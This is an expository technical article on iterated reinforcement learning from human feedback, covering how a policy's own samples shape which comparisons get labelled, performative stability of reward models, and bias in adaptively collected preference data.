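# Preference learning when the learner's own policy chooses which comparisons people label

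## How does a learning agent come to choose the comparisons that people label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human judgement when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare two outputs and say which is better. Engineers fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, to those answers, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first tried the method at scale on video games and simulated robots, and developers of chat assistants such as Claude and Llama later adopted it.

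In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. A comparison is a pair of outputs shown together to a labeler. Often the policy itself produces both outputs. It "chooses" the comparisons only in the sense that labelers will almost never see an output to which it gives almost no probability. The policy need not deliberate about what people should see.

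The labels shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy supplies the next pairs for people to label. Most guarantees about learning from data assume that the learner does not influence where the data comes from, so it is not obvious which of them still hold here.

### One round, with formulas

Here $x$ denotes a prompt and $y$ an output. The process starts with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Each round begins with prompts from some distribution $\rho$. For each prompt, the reference policy generates two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a labeler picks one.

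Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward that people's choices supposedly reflect. When two outputs have equal reward, people choose each half the time. They choose an output with one unit more reward than the other 73% of the time, and one with three units more 95% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this scale to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

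The reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, stands in for the unknown $r^*$. Engineers choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. With $y_i^+$ for the output that the labeler preferred in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the other, the fit is

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

This sum depends only on differences between rewards, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. This does not matter, because the next step does not depend on that level either.

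The last step trains a policy $\pi$ to score well without straying too far from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\hat\phi}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and those of the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how much departure costs. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, build their theory of RLHF on this objective, which has an exact solution:

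$$\pi_{\hat\phi}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_{\hat\phi}(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_{\hat\phi}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Written in terms of this policy, the objective for a single prompt is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat\phi})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\hat\phi}$, so this policy maximizes the objective.

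A small $\beta$ makes the policy very sensitive to the scores. When two outputs differ by one unit of reward, people prefer the better one 73% of the time. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the trained policy produces the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives even lower values of $\beta$, 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At such values the formula presumably describes a limit that training never reaches, since Meta's engineers stopped after 200 to 400 iterations.

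### Closing the loop

In iterated RLHF, the pairs come from the policy being trained rather than from a fixed one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give the procedure as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In round $t$, the previous round's policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, generates two outputs for each prompt. Labelers compare them, engineers fit a new reward model, and training against that reward model gives $\pi_t$. Versions of the procedure differ in how they treat old comparisons. In the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the dataset grows, so each reward model learns from the outputs of every policy so far. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, define the reward model's loss only on the current policy's outputs.

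Fresh comparisons are collected during training, even though labelling once is much simpler, because a reward model fitted to old outputs is unreliable on new ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem as distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting policy's samples, but training then relies on its scores for samples from a quite different policy. The KL penalty limits the distance between the two policies, and fresh comparisons reduce the mismatch by training the reward model on the current policy's samples.

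When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The agent was optimizing a reward model that captured only part of the goal.

The exact solution above also implies that fresh labels on the policy's own samples correct overrated outputs more reliably than underrated ones. If the reward model overrates an output, the next policy produces it often, so labelers see it often and their answers can correct the score. But if the reward model underrates an output by one unit at $\beta = 0.1$, that output becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to its competitors than it should be, and people may never get the chance to label it. This is one reason theorists of the online loop focus so much on exploration, the deliberate sampling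 of outputs that do not currently look best.

### From game clips to weekly batches

Deep RLHF has used comparisons from the current policy since it began. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all comparisons so far. Each clip was a trajectory segment, a sequence of observations and actions lasting one or two seconds. In the simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with about 700 human answers performed close to those trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed.

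Ziegler and colleagues applied the scheme to language, with labelers picking the best of four texts. In the online version, they retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy improved. Labelers preferred this policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a policy trained on a single early batch of labels 71% of the time. Fresh data made no visible difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style, perhaps because such tasks need so little data. The judges came from the same labeling company as the training data, so the 71% measures how well the summaries pleased that company's labelers, not whether they were better by some other standard.

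With chat models, the loop ran more slowly because it depended on a labelling workforce. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF", in which new policies went out to crowdworkers roughly every week for about five weeks and brought in 22,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues adopted this method because their reward model became less reliable as scores rose, which they attributed to a shortage of good outputs in the data. A policy trained to score highly is well suited to producing such outputs.

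The learner's policy produces outputs that resemble one another. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF narrows the range of a policy's outputs, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the pairs varied. They also found the newer comparisons harder to predict. Their final reward model agreed with labelers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original models and 67% of those from the online models.

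Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, again in weekly batches. Its engineers warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy unless it is trained on outputs from the latest policy, so they gathered new comparisons before each new round of tuning. They too made the paired responses more varied, drawing them from two different model variants and varying the randomness of the sampling. The textbook picture, in which one policy generates both outputs, therefore simplifies what these companies did. Neither company released everything that others would need to repeat the work, so *RLHF Workflow* (2024) offered an open recipe for the online loop.

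Public information for 2025 and 2026 is limited. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as rarely a single pass, because developers update preference data and reward models as they go. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a guide to current practice, that vendors still deliver human comparisons weekly, typically over about six weeks. Practitioners call data "on-policy" if it comes from the current family of models, whereas the technical meaning requires data from the latest version of the policy. AI models now supply many of the labels, but Lambert notes that it is not known how the leading laboratories divide the work between people and AI labelers.

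In documented examples with AI labelers, collecting answers from the learner's own policy is common but not universal. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the latest policy answers all the training prompts every few hundred training steps, an expert model grades the answers, and the reward model trains on the grades. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. Those pairs do not depend on Olmo's own policy, and nobody needs to label them.

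### Generating pairs and picking among them

A second mechanism, easily confused with the loop, also helps determine which comparisons people label. After a policy generates a pool of candidates, an algorithm can pick the pairs whose labels would be most informative. Christiano and colleagues used both mechanisms. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, scored them with an ensemble of three reward models, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this selection led to worse performance than picking pairs at random from the same pool.

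*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates the effect of sampling from the current policy from the effect of selecting uncertain pairs. Its offline method takes every pair from the starting policy. Its online method samples sixteen responses from the current policy and sends two of them, chosen at random, for labelling. A third method samples the same way but sends the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across an ensemble of a hundred reward estimates. The online method outperformed the offline one, and selecting pairs by uncertainty improved results further. With both, training needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. The labels came from a reward model that follows the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the figure might differ with real people.

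Picking at random does not reduce the dependence on the policy, because the policy generated all sixteen candidates. An uncertainty score can only reweight those candidates.

### Three ways for the data to depend on the policy

One labelled comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a pair $(y_1, y_2)$ and an answer $c$. Its probability splits into three factors:

$$p_\pi(x, y_1, y_2, c) = \rho(x)\; q_\pi(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; \ell(c \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

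The factor $q_\pi$ is the pair distribution, the probability that a labeler sees a given pair. If the policy generates both outputs independently and nobody filters them, it is $\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)$. The factor $\ell$ is the label law, the probability of each answer once the pair is fixed. The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption only about $\ell$. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) draws prompt, pair and label in the same order but allows the label law to take any form.

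Theorists usually assume that the prompt distribution $\rho$ is fixed, which suits single questions better than conversations. In the Anthropic interface, the dialogue continued from whichever response the crowdworker chose, so the prompt for the next comparison included the policy's earlier responses. This meant that $\rho$ also changed as the policy changed.

In the mildest case, the prompts stay fixed and **only the pairs change**. People answer any given pair as they always would, and some setting of the reward model reproduces their choice probabilities exactly (the class of reward models is then *realizable*). A new policy changes which differences in reward the data measure well, but not the true differences. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that with unlimited data and a Bradley-Terry label law, the optimum of certain training objectives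 does not depend on how the pairs were sampled, though they add that this invariance is fragile.

It can fail when **the pairs change and the reward model is misspecified**, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches people's choices. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the policy mostly produces B, nearly all informative comparisons are between B and either A or C. The fitted scores then rank A first and C last, and predict that A beats C about 84% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. If the policy mostly produces A, the fitted scores rank C first and B last, even though people's preferences are the same, because the scores are now fitted mostly to comparisons with A.

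Finally, **the label law itself may change**, so that $\ell$ becomes $\ell_\pi$ and the same pair gets different answers depending on what the policy has been showing people. Bai and colleagues reported a possible example. Some of their older models scored differently than in earlier tests, and one explanation they offered was that crowdworkers' expectations had shifted after a period of talking mostly to better models. They also reported that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, which alters the label law for reasons unrelated to the policy. Data from a live project will rarely separate these two causes. A frozen AI judge that gets the same instructions each time and has no memory of earlier pairs cannot drift in this way. Using one doesn't fix misspecification, because the reward model may be just as unable to represent the judge's preferences as it was to represent people's.

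## What do performative stability and optimality mean for a reward model?

A reward model helps create its own future training data, and other predictions can also influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2021) built a general theory of such predictions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is called performative because saying it performs the act of promising.

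### Stable models and optimal models

The theory starts from a distribution map, a function $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$ that takes a model with parameters $\theta$ to the distribution of data that follows its deployment. Write $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ for the model's average loss on data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it induces:

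$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

Perdomo and colleagues then define two kinds of solution:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})), \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

A *performatively stable* model, $\theta_{PS}$, has the lowest loss of any model on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ induces, so retraining on that data cannot lower its loss. A *performatively optimal* model, $\theta_{PO}$, has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that the model itself induces. If every model induces the same data, both definitions reduce to ordinary learning. In general, neither property implies the other.

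Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Engineers can deploy the model, collect data, refit, and see whether the refitted model does better. To confirm optimality, they would have to know what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data contain nothing that contradicts the model, though a better model may exist.

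### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each flip, a forecaster sees a clue $X$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and announces a probability of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The actual probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X,$$

where $\mu$ is the coin's own tilt and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback from the forecast. The loss is the squared error. Take $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

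If the forecaster ignores the feedback, the best choice is $\theta = 0.2$. But announcing that forecast raises the actual tilt to $0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. Refitting to the new flips gives $\theta = 0.24$, which raises the tilt to 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. The process stops there because a forecast with $\theta = 0.25$ produces a tilt of exactly 0.25. In general, this stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$.

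To find the optimum, write out the performative risk:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2 = 0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.6\,\theta^2.$$

This is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33.

| Solution | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads when $X=+1$ | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
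| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Only the stable forecast is accurate. The optimal one is overconfident by almost seven percentage points, but more confident forecasts also make the coin more predictable, and up to $\theta = 0.33$ that gain outweighs the added error. Retraining from the optimum would gradually move $\theta$ back to 0.25.

The gap can be much larger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs a case in which a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% has the highest performative risk of any forecast. Forecasting 0 or 1 makes the outcome nearly certain and reduces the risk to 0.01.

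There may also be no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Each refitted model then produces the opposite of its forecast, so the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Randomizing between models can restore a form of stability in such cases, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a way to find stable mixtures even when the data change abruptly from one model to the next.

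### The reward model as the deployed model

Wolf and colleagues apply these definitions to iterated RLHF in an appendix. The reward model takes the place of the deployed model, even though users never interact with it directly. Engineers train a policy on it, and that policy produces the data. With $\pi_\phi$ for the policy that is optimal for the reward model $r_\phi$, and with the factors from the previous section, the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is

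$$x \sim \rho, \qquad y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x), \qquad c \sim \ell(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's answer. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it, labeling that policy's pairs and refitting would give the same reward model.

A distribution map fits practice imperfectly because it assumes that the same reward model always induces the same data, regardless of which models came before. That holds if engineers restart the policy from the same reference policy in each round and train it to the optimum. If they continue from the last round's policy, as Wolf and colleagues do in some of their experiments, the data can also depend on earlier reward models. And when engineers keep old comparisons, they refit the reward model to a mixture of data from several policies.

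RLHF also differs from the coin example in what the model changes. The forecaster's announcement changes the probability of heads for a given clue, which corresponds to changing the label law. In the mildest case of RLHF, the label law is fixed, and a new reward model changes only how often each pair comes up.

### Why the true reward is always stable

Suppose that the label law is fixed and that the true reward $r^*$ belongs to the class of reward models. Take a single pair for which people prefer $y_1$ with probability $p$, while the reward model predicts $\hat p$. The expected loss on that pair is

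$$-p\log\hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p) = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable people's answers are and does not depend on the reward model. The KL term is zero if $\hat p = p$ and positive otherwise. Since the true reward predicts $p$ correctly for every pair, no reward model has a lower expected loss on any pair or mixture of pairs. This includes the mixture that the true reward induces, so the true reward is stable.

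The argument needs no assumption about how smoothly or strongly the data respond to the reward model, but it does assume unlimited labels and an unregularized loss. Gauthier and colleagues add a regularization term to their reward model's loss, which can pull the best fit away from $r^*$. Stability also does not guarantee that retraining from a different starting point will ever reach the true reward. Whether it does depends on how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the scores.

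### Wrong reward models that no label corrects

The same calculation identifies every other stable point. The true reward reaches the lowest possible loss, $H(p)$, on each pair. A stable reward model must therefore match the true reward on every pair that its own policy shows labelers, but it can be wrong by any amount about outputs that the policy never shows.

In the exact solution from the previous section, every output that the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability. With unlimited labels, people would eventually see all of these outputs, and only the true reward would be stable (up to a constant for each prompt). A wrong reward model can be exactly stable only if something cuts the probability of one of these outputs to zero. A common sampling method called "top-p" does this. Wolf and colleagues generated their pairs with top-p set to 0.9, which draws each token (a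 piece of text) only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

Consider a prompt with three possible outputs, each one token long. Their true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, the reference policy produces them equally often, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C at $-2$. The trained policy then produces A 70.5% of the time, B 26% and C 3.5%. A and B together exceed 90%, so the sampling rule removes C.

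| Output | True reward | Share of samples under the true reward | Faulty score | Share of samples under the faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| B | 0 | 0% | 0 | 27% |
| C | 2 | 73% | −2 | 0% |

Labelers now see only A and B. They prefer A 73% of the time, as the faulty model predicts, and their answers give no information about C. Any score for C below about $-0.9$ would also go uncorrected, so this small problem has infinitely many stable points.

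The loss does not reveal the fault either. Under the true reward, labelers see C and A, which also differ by one unit and appear in the same proportions. Both reward models therefore have a performative risk of 0.650, counting pairs of identical outputs as evenly matched, but the average true reward of the sampled outputs is 1.73 under the true reward and 0.73 under the faulty scores. Wolf and colleagues say that a stable reward model would not be over-optimized. That is true here in the sense that the faulty model does not overrate any output the policy shows, but the policy still misses the best output.

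The error may not persist, because data without C do not determine a score for C. If engineers fit each new reward model from a generic starting point, as Wolf and colleagues did, C's score will depend on how the model generalizes from A and B. If the engineers kept old comparisons that include C, those would contradict the low score.

Without the sampling cut-off, C would appear in about 7% of pairs at $\beta = 1$, and labels would soon correct its score. At $\beta = 0.1$, its probability falls to about one in ten trillion. The faulty model is then not strictly stable, but no realistic labelling budget would be large enough to distinguish it from a stable one.

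Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved a result of this kind for online direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Their example has only two outputs, and the reference policy rarely produces the better one. With a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ falls, every policy the method produces stays well short of the optimum for at least $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one comparison each. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$, the two values that Meta reported for Llama 2. The reference policy was chosen to make learning hard, so these figures are not forecasts for real systems.

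Adding an incentive to explore does not always help. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied VPO, an algorithm that favours reward estimates that predict a large improvement over a baseline policy. In their example, one output is good and two are equally poor. The first random pair misses the good output with probability 4/9. For some baselines, VPO can then keep comparing the two poor outputs, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, this lasts for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

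All of these errors are underratings, which fresh labels correct less reliably than overratings. Gauthier and colleagues describe a loop in which retraining reinforces overratings, but they found this loop especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

### Why the performative optimum is the wrong goal

If stability can leave such errors in place, performative optimality may look like the better target. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, propose something very close to it. They argue that standard RLHF uses an incorrect objective because it ignores the effect of the reward model on the data. Their alternative is to choose the reward model that best predicts labels on pairs from its own optimal policy, which is the performative optimum of the log loss. (Gauthier and colleagues reverse the roles and have the policy anticipate how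 the reward model will change.)

The entropy term causes the problem. Even a perfect reward model has an expected loss of 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on a pair that splits people evenly, but only 0.325 nats on a pair that splits them 90 to 10. A reward model can therefore achieve a lower loss by inducing comparisons on which people agree more.

Suppose that A and B are equally good and that people prefer either of them to a poor output C 90% of the time, a difference of 2.2 units of reward. The reference policy again produces all three equally often and $\beta = 1$, but there is no sampling cut-off. Under the true reward, the policy produces A and B 47% of the time each and C 5%. Most comparisons are evenly matched, and the performative risk is 0.656. If we lower B's score to $-10$, the policy produces A 90% of the time and C 10%, and the performative risk falls to 0.627.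 The loss improves because the policy almost never produces B, a good output, and produces the poor one about twice as often.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts, which they call learning and steering. For a current model $\phi$ and a candidate $\phi'$,

$$\text{PR}(\phi') = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\phi', \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\phi', \mathcal{D}(\phi')) - \text{Risk}(\phi', \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

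In the example, the current model is the true reward and the candidate is the distorted one. The distorted model has a high loss on the current data, about 3.5, because it gives A a probability near 1 of beating B. Steering then removes nearly all the pairs that expose this mistake, which lowers the loss by 2.9.

Similar problems arise when predictions affect people directly. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) models patients whose illness becomes more likely to progress after a pessimistic diagnosis. If the effect is as strong as the model allows, a classifier that gives everyone the pessimistic diagnosis is never wrong. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) warns more generally that minimizing loss in such settings can amount to inducing people to behave in ways that are easy to classify, whether or not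 that benefits them.

RLHF should be judged by the value of the resulting policy under the true reward. We measure this with $V(\phi)$, the objective $J$ from the previous section evaluated at $\pi_\phi$ with $r^*$ in place of the fitted reward. The true reward maximizes $V$, because $\pi_{r^*}$ is the exact solution of this objective. In the last example, $V$ falls from 1.85 to 1.20 when the distorted scores replace the true ones, even though the loss improves. $V$ is a good measure only to the extent that people's choices reflect what is good for them.

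The general framework of Chakraborty and colleagues can accommodate an objective like $V$, since its upper level can score the policy by any measure of merit. They use the log loss only in their RLHF version. Their method needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve simulated robotics tasks. The log-loss objective permits steering towards easy comparisons, but this effect need not dominate in every problem.

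The entropy term also makes agreement with labelers harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with labelers less on newer comparisons, but the model was not necessarily worse there. Even a perfect reward model would show such a drop if the policy produced two good answers instead of one good and one bad. To learn which of two reward models predicts people better, engineers need to test both on the same pairs.

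## Are the labels still unbiased when the policy picks the pairs?

The argument that the true reward is always stable assumed unlimited labels. Real projects have limited labels, and earlier labels influence which pairs come next, so the comparisons are not independent draws from a fixed source.

When the policy picks the pairs, labels and fitting equations stay unbiased under fairly mild conditions, but estimates generally do not. A label is unbiased if the labeler gives each answer with the probability that the label law sets for that pair. A fitting equation is unbiased if the true parameters satisfy it on average. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole project equals the true value.

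### Why the labels stay fair

The order of events matters most. The online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues sets the policies using all past data, then samples a prompt and a pair, and only then collects the label.

Write $H_{i-1}$ for everything on record before comparison $i$. Let $c_i = 1$ if the labeler prefers $y_{i,1}$ and $c_i = 0$ otherwise. The reward model predicts $c_i = 1$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta_i(\phi))$, where $\Delta_i(\phi) = r_\phi(x_i, y_{i,1}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{i,2})$. Suppose that the true parameters $\phi^*$ reproduce people's choice probabilities. The log-likelihood of one label is

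$$c_i\log\sigma(\Delta_i(\phi)) + (1-c_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i(\phi))\big),$$

and its gradient at the true parameters is

$$g_i = \big(c_i - \sigma(\Delta_i(\phi^*))\big)\,\nabla_\phi \Delta_i(\phi^*).$$

Statisticians call this gradient the score, which has nothing to do with the scores that a reward model gives to outputs. Once the pair is fixed, only $c_i$ is random, and its average is $\sigma(\Delta_i(\phi^*))$. Therefore

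$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_i \mid H_{i-1}, x_i, y_{i,1}, y_{i,2}\big] = 0.$$

If people prefer the first output 73% of the time, the bracket in $g_i$ equals 0.27 in 73% of cases and −0.73 in the other 27%, so it averages to zero. The same holds for every pair the policy might have shown, so it also holds on average over those pairs, and $\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid H_{i-1}] = 0$.

The calculation does not depend on the rule for choosing pairs, so the rule may favour outputs that won earlier comparisons, or pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Even the prompt may depend on earlier answers, as it did in Anthropic's interface.

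For the same reason, the fit needs no correction. Each comparison's probability has three factors, and only the factor for the label contains $\phi$. The maximum-likelihood parameters are therefore the same as if the pairs had been fixed in advance.

The argument holds only if some $\phi^*$ matches people's choices on every pair and labelers' answers to a given pair do not depend on what they saw earlier.

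### Confidence sets without independence

The gradients $g_i$ form a *martingale difference sequence*, meaning that each term averages zero given everything before it. The usual example is a gambler in a fair game, who can set each stake using everything seen so far but still has expected winnings of zero.

Such terms may depend on one another, but they are uncorrelated because $g_j$, the gradient from comparison $j$, still averages zero once all earlier gradients are known. Their variances therefore add up as they would for independent data, and the sum of $n$ gradients typically grows like $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, if no term exceeds 1 in size, the sum of 10,000 terms has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 272 in either direction, which is an average of 0.027 per comparison.

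To turn this into a statement about the reward model, Xiong and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in $d$ features of the prompt and output. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two outputs in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how thoroughly the comparisons have tested each direction in feature space. For a fixed dataset, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

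$$\sqrt{(\hat\phi-\phi^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\phi-\phi^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-B}+e^{B}}.$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the parameters, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of $B$. Labels on pairs with a large reward difference carry little information, so the bound loosens quickly as rewards spread out. The factor $1/\gamma$ is about 5 at $B=1$ and about 150 at $B=5$.

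For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most the right-hand side times $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$. If 10,000 comparisons have tested one direction and 100 have tested another, the bound is roughly ten times tighter in the first. The bound still holds when the policy chooses the pairs, but how tight it is depends on which pairs the policy chooses.

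When the algorithm picks one pair per round for $T$ rounds, Xiong and colleagues use a bound of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)}/\gamma$. With $d=100$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3.4 times as wide as the bound for fixed data, ignoring constants and the $\lambda$ term. They say the extra logarithm comes from bounding the error in all rounds at once.

The main tool for such bounds is a *self-normalized* martingale inequality, which compares the summed gradients with the information gathered so far. That information is random because the policy's choices depend on earlier labels. Xiong and colleagues add the elliptical potential lemma, which limits how often a new pair can be unlike all previous ones. If $\lambda=1$ and no $z_i$ is longer than 1, the factor $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$ exceeds one half for at most about $23d$ pairs, however long training lasts. Theorems about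 how fast online RLHF improves the policy use this limit.

### How fair labels give biased estimates

Suppose labelers compare an output with a fixed rival that it truly beats half the time. Engineers request one comparison, then drop the output if it loses or request one more comparison if it wins.

| Results | Probability | Estimated win rate | Wins minus half the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
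| Loss | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Win, loss | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win, win | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |

The estimated win rate averages 0.375 rather than 0.5, although every label was a fair coin toss. The last column, which is the fitting equation evaluated at the true win rate, still averages zero. The bias comes from dividing by the number of comparisons, which depends on the results. A thousand such outputs would give about 750 wins in 1,500 comparisons, so the pooled win rate is correct, but the average of their separate win rates is too low.

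More labels do not necessarily reduce the bias. If engineers keep comparing each output until its first loss, with no limit on the number of comparisons, the average estimate falls further, to $1-\ln 2$, or about 0.307.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under two general conditions, every option's sample mean falls below its true mean on average, unless the number of samples from that option does not depend on its results. First, all else being equal, a better average so far must never make an option less likely to be picked. Second, when an option is not picked, its past results must not affect which of the others is. The bias arises because an option with a lucky start gets more samples, which pull its average back towards the truth, while one with an unlucky start gets few and keeps its low average. In RLHF, overrated outputs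 likewise get more labels, which can correct the error, while underrated outputs get few and tend to stay underrated.

Exploration reduces the bias in the best option's estimated value. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that this bias soon disappeared under an algorithm that gives extra credit to options with few samples. An algorithm that always picked the current leader could get stuck on an inferior option, leaving the best one underrated.

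The theorem is about separate averages, whereas a reward model shares parameters across outputs and scores each one relative to its opponents, so it can overestimate or underestimate. Selecting the output with the highest estimate also creates an upward bias, the opposite of the theorem's. If two equally good outputs have independent estimation errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. A policy trained to maximize reward makes this kind of selection constantly. Xiong and colleagues note that the reward model's error on the trained policy's own outputs is hard to bound, because the same data determined both the reward model and the policy.

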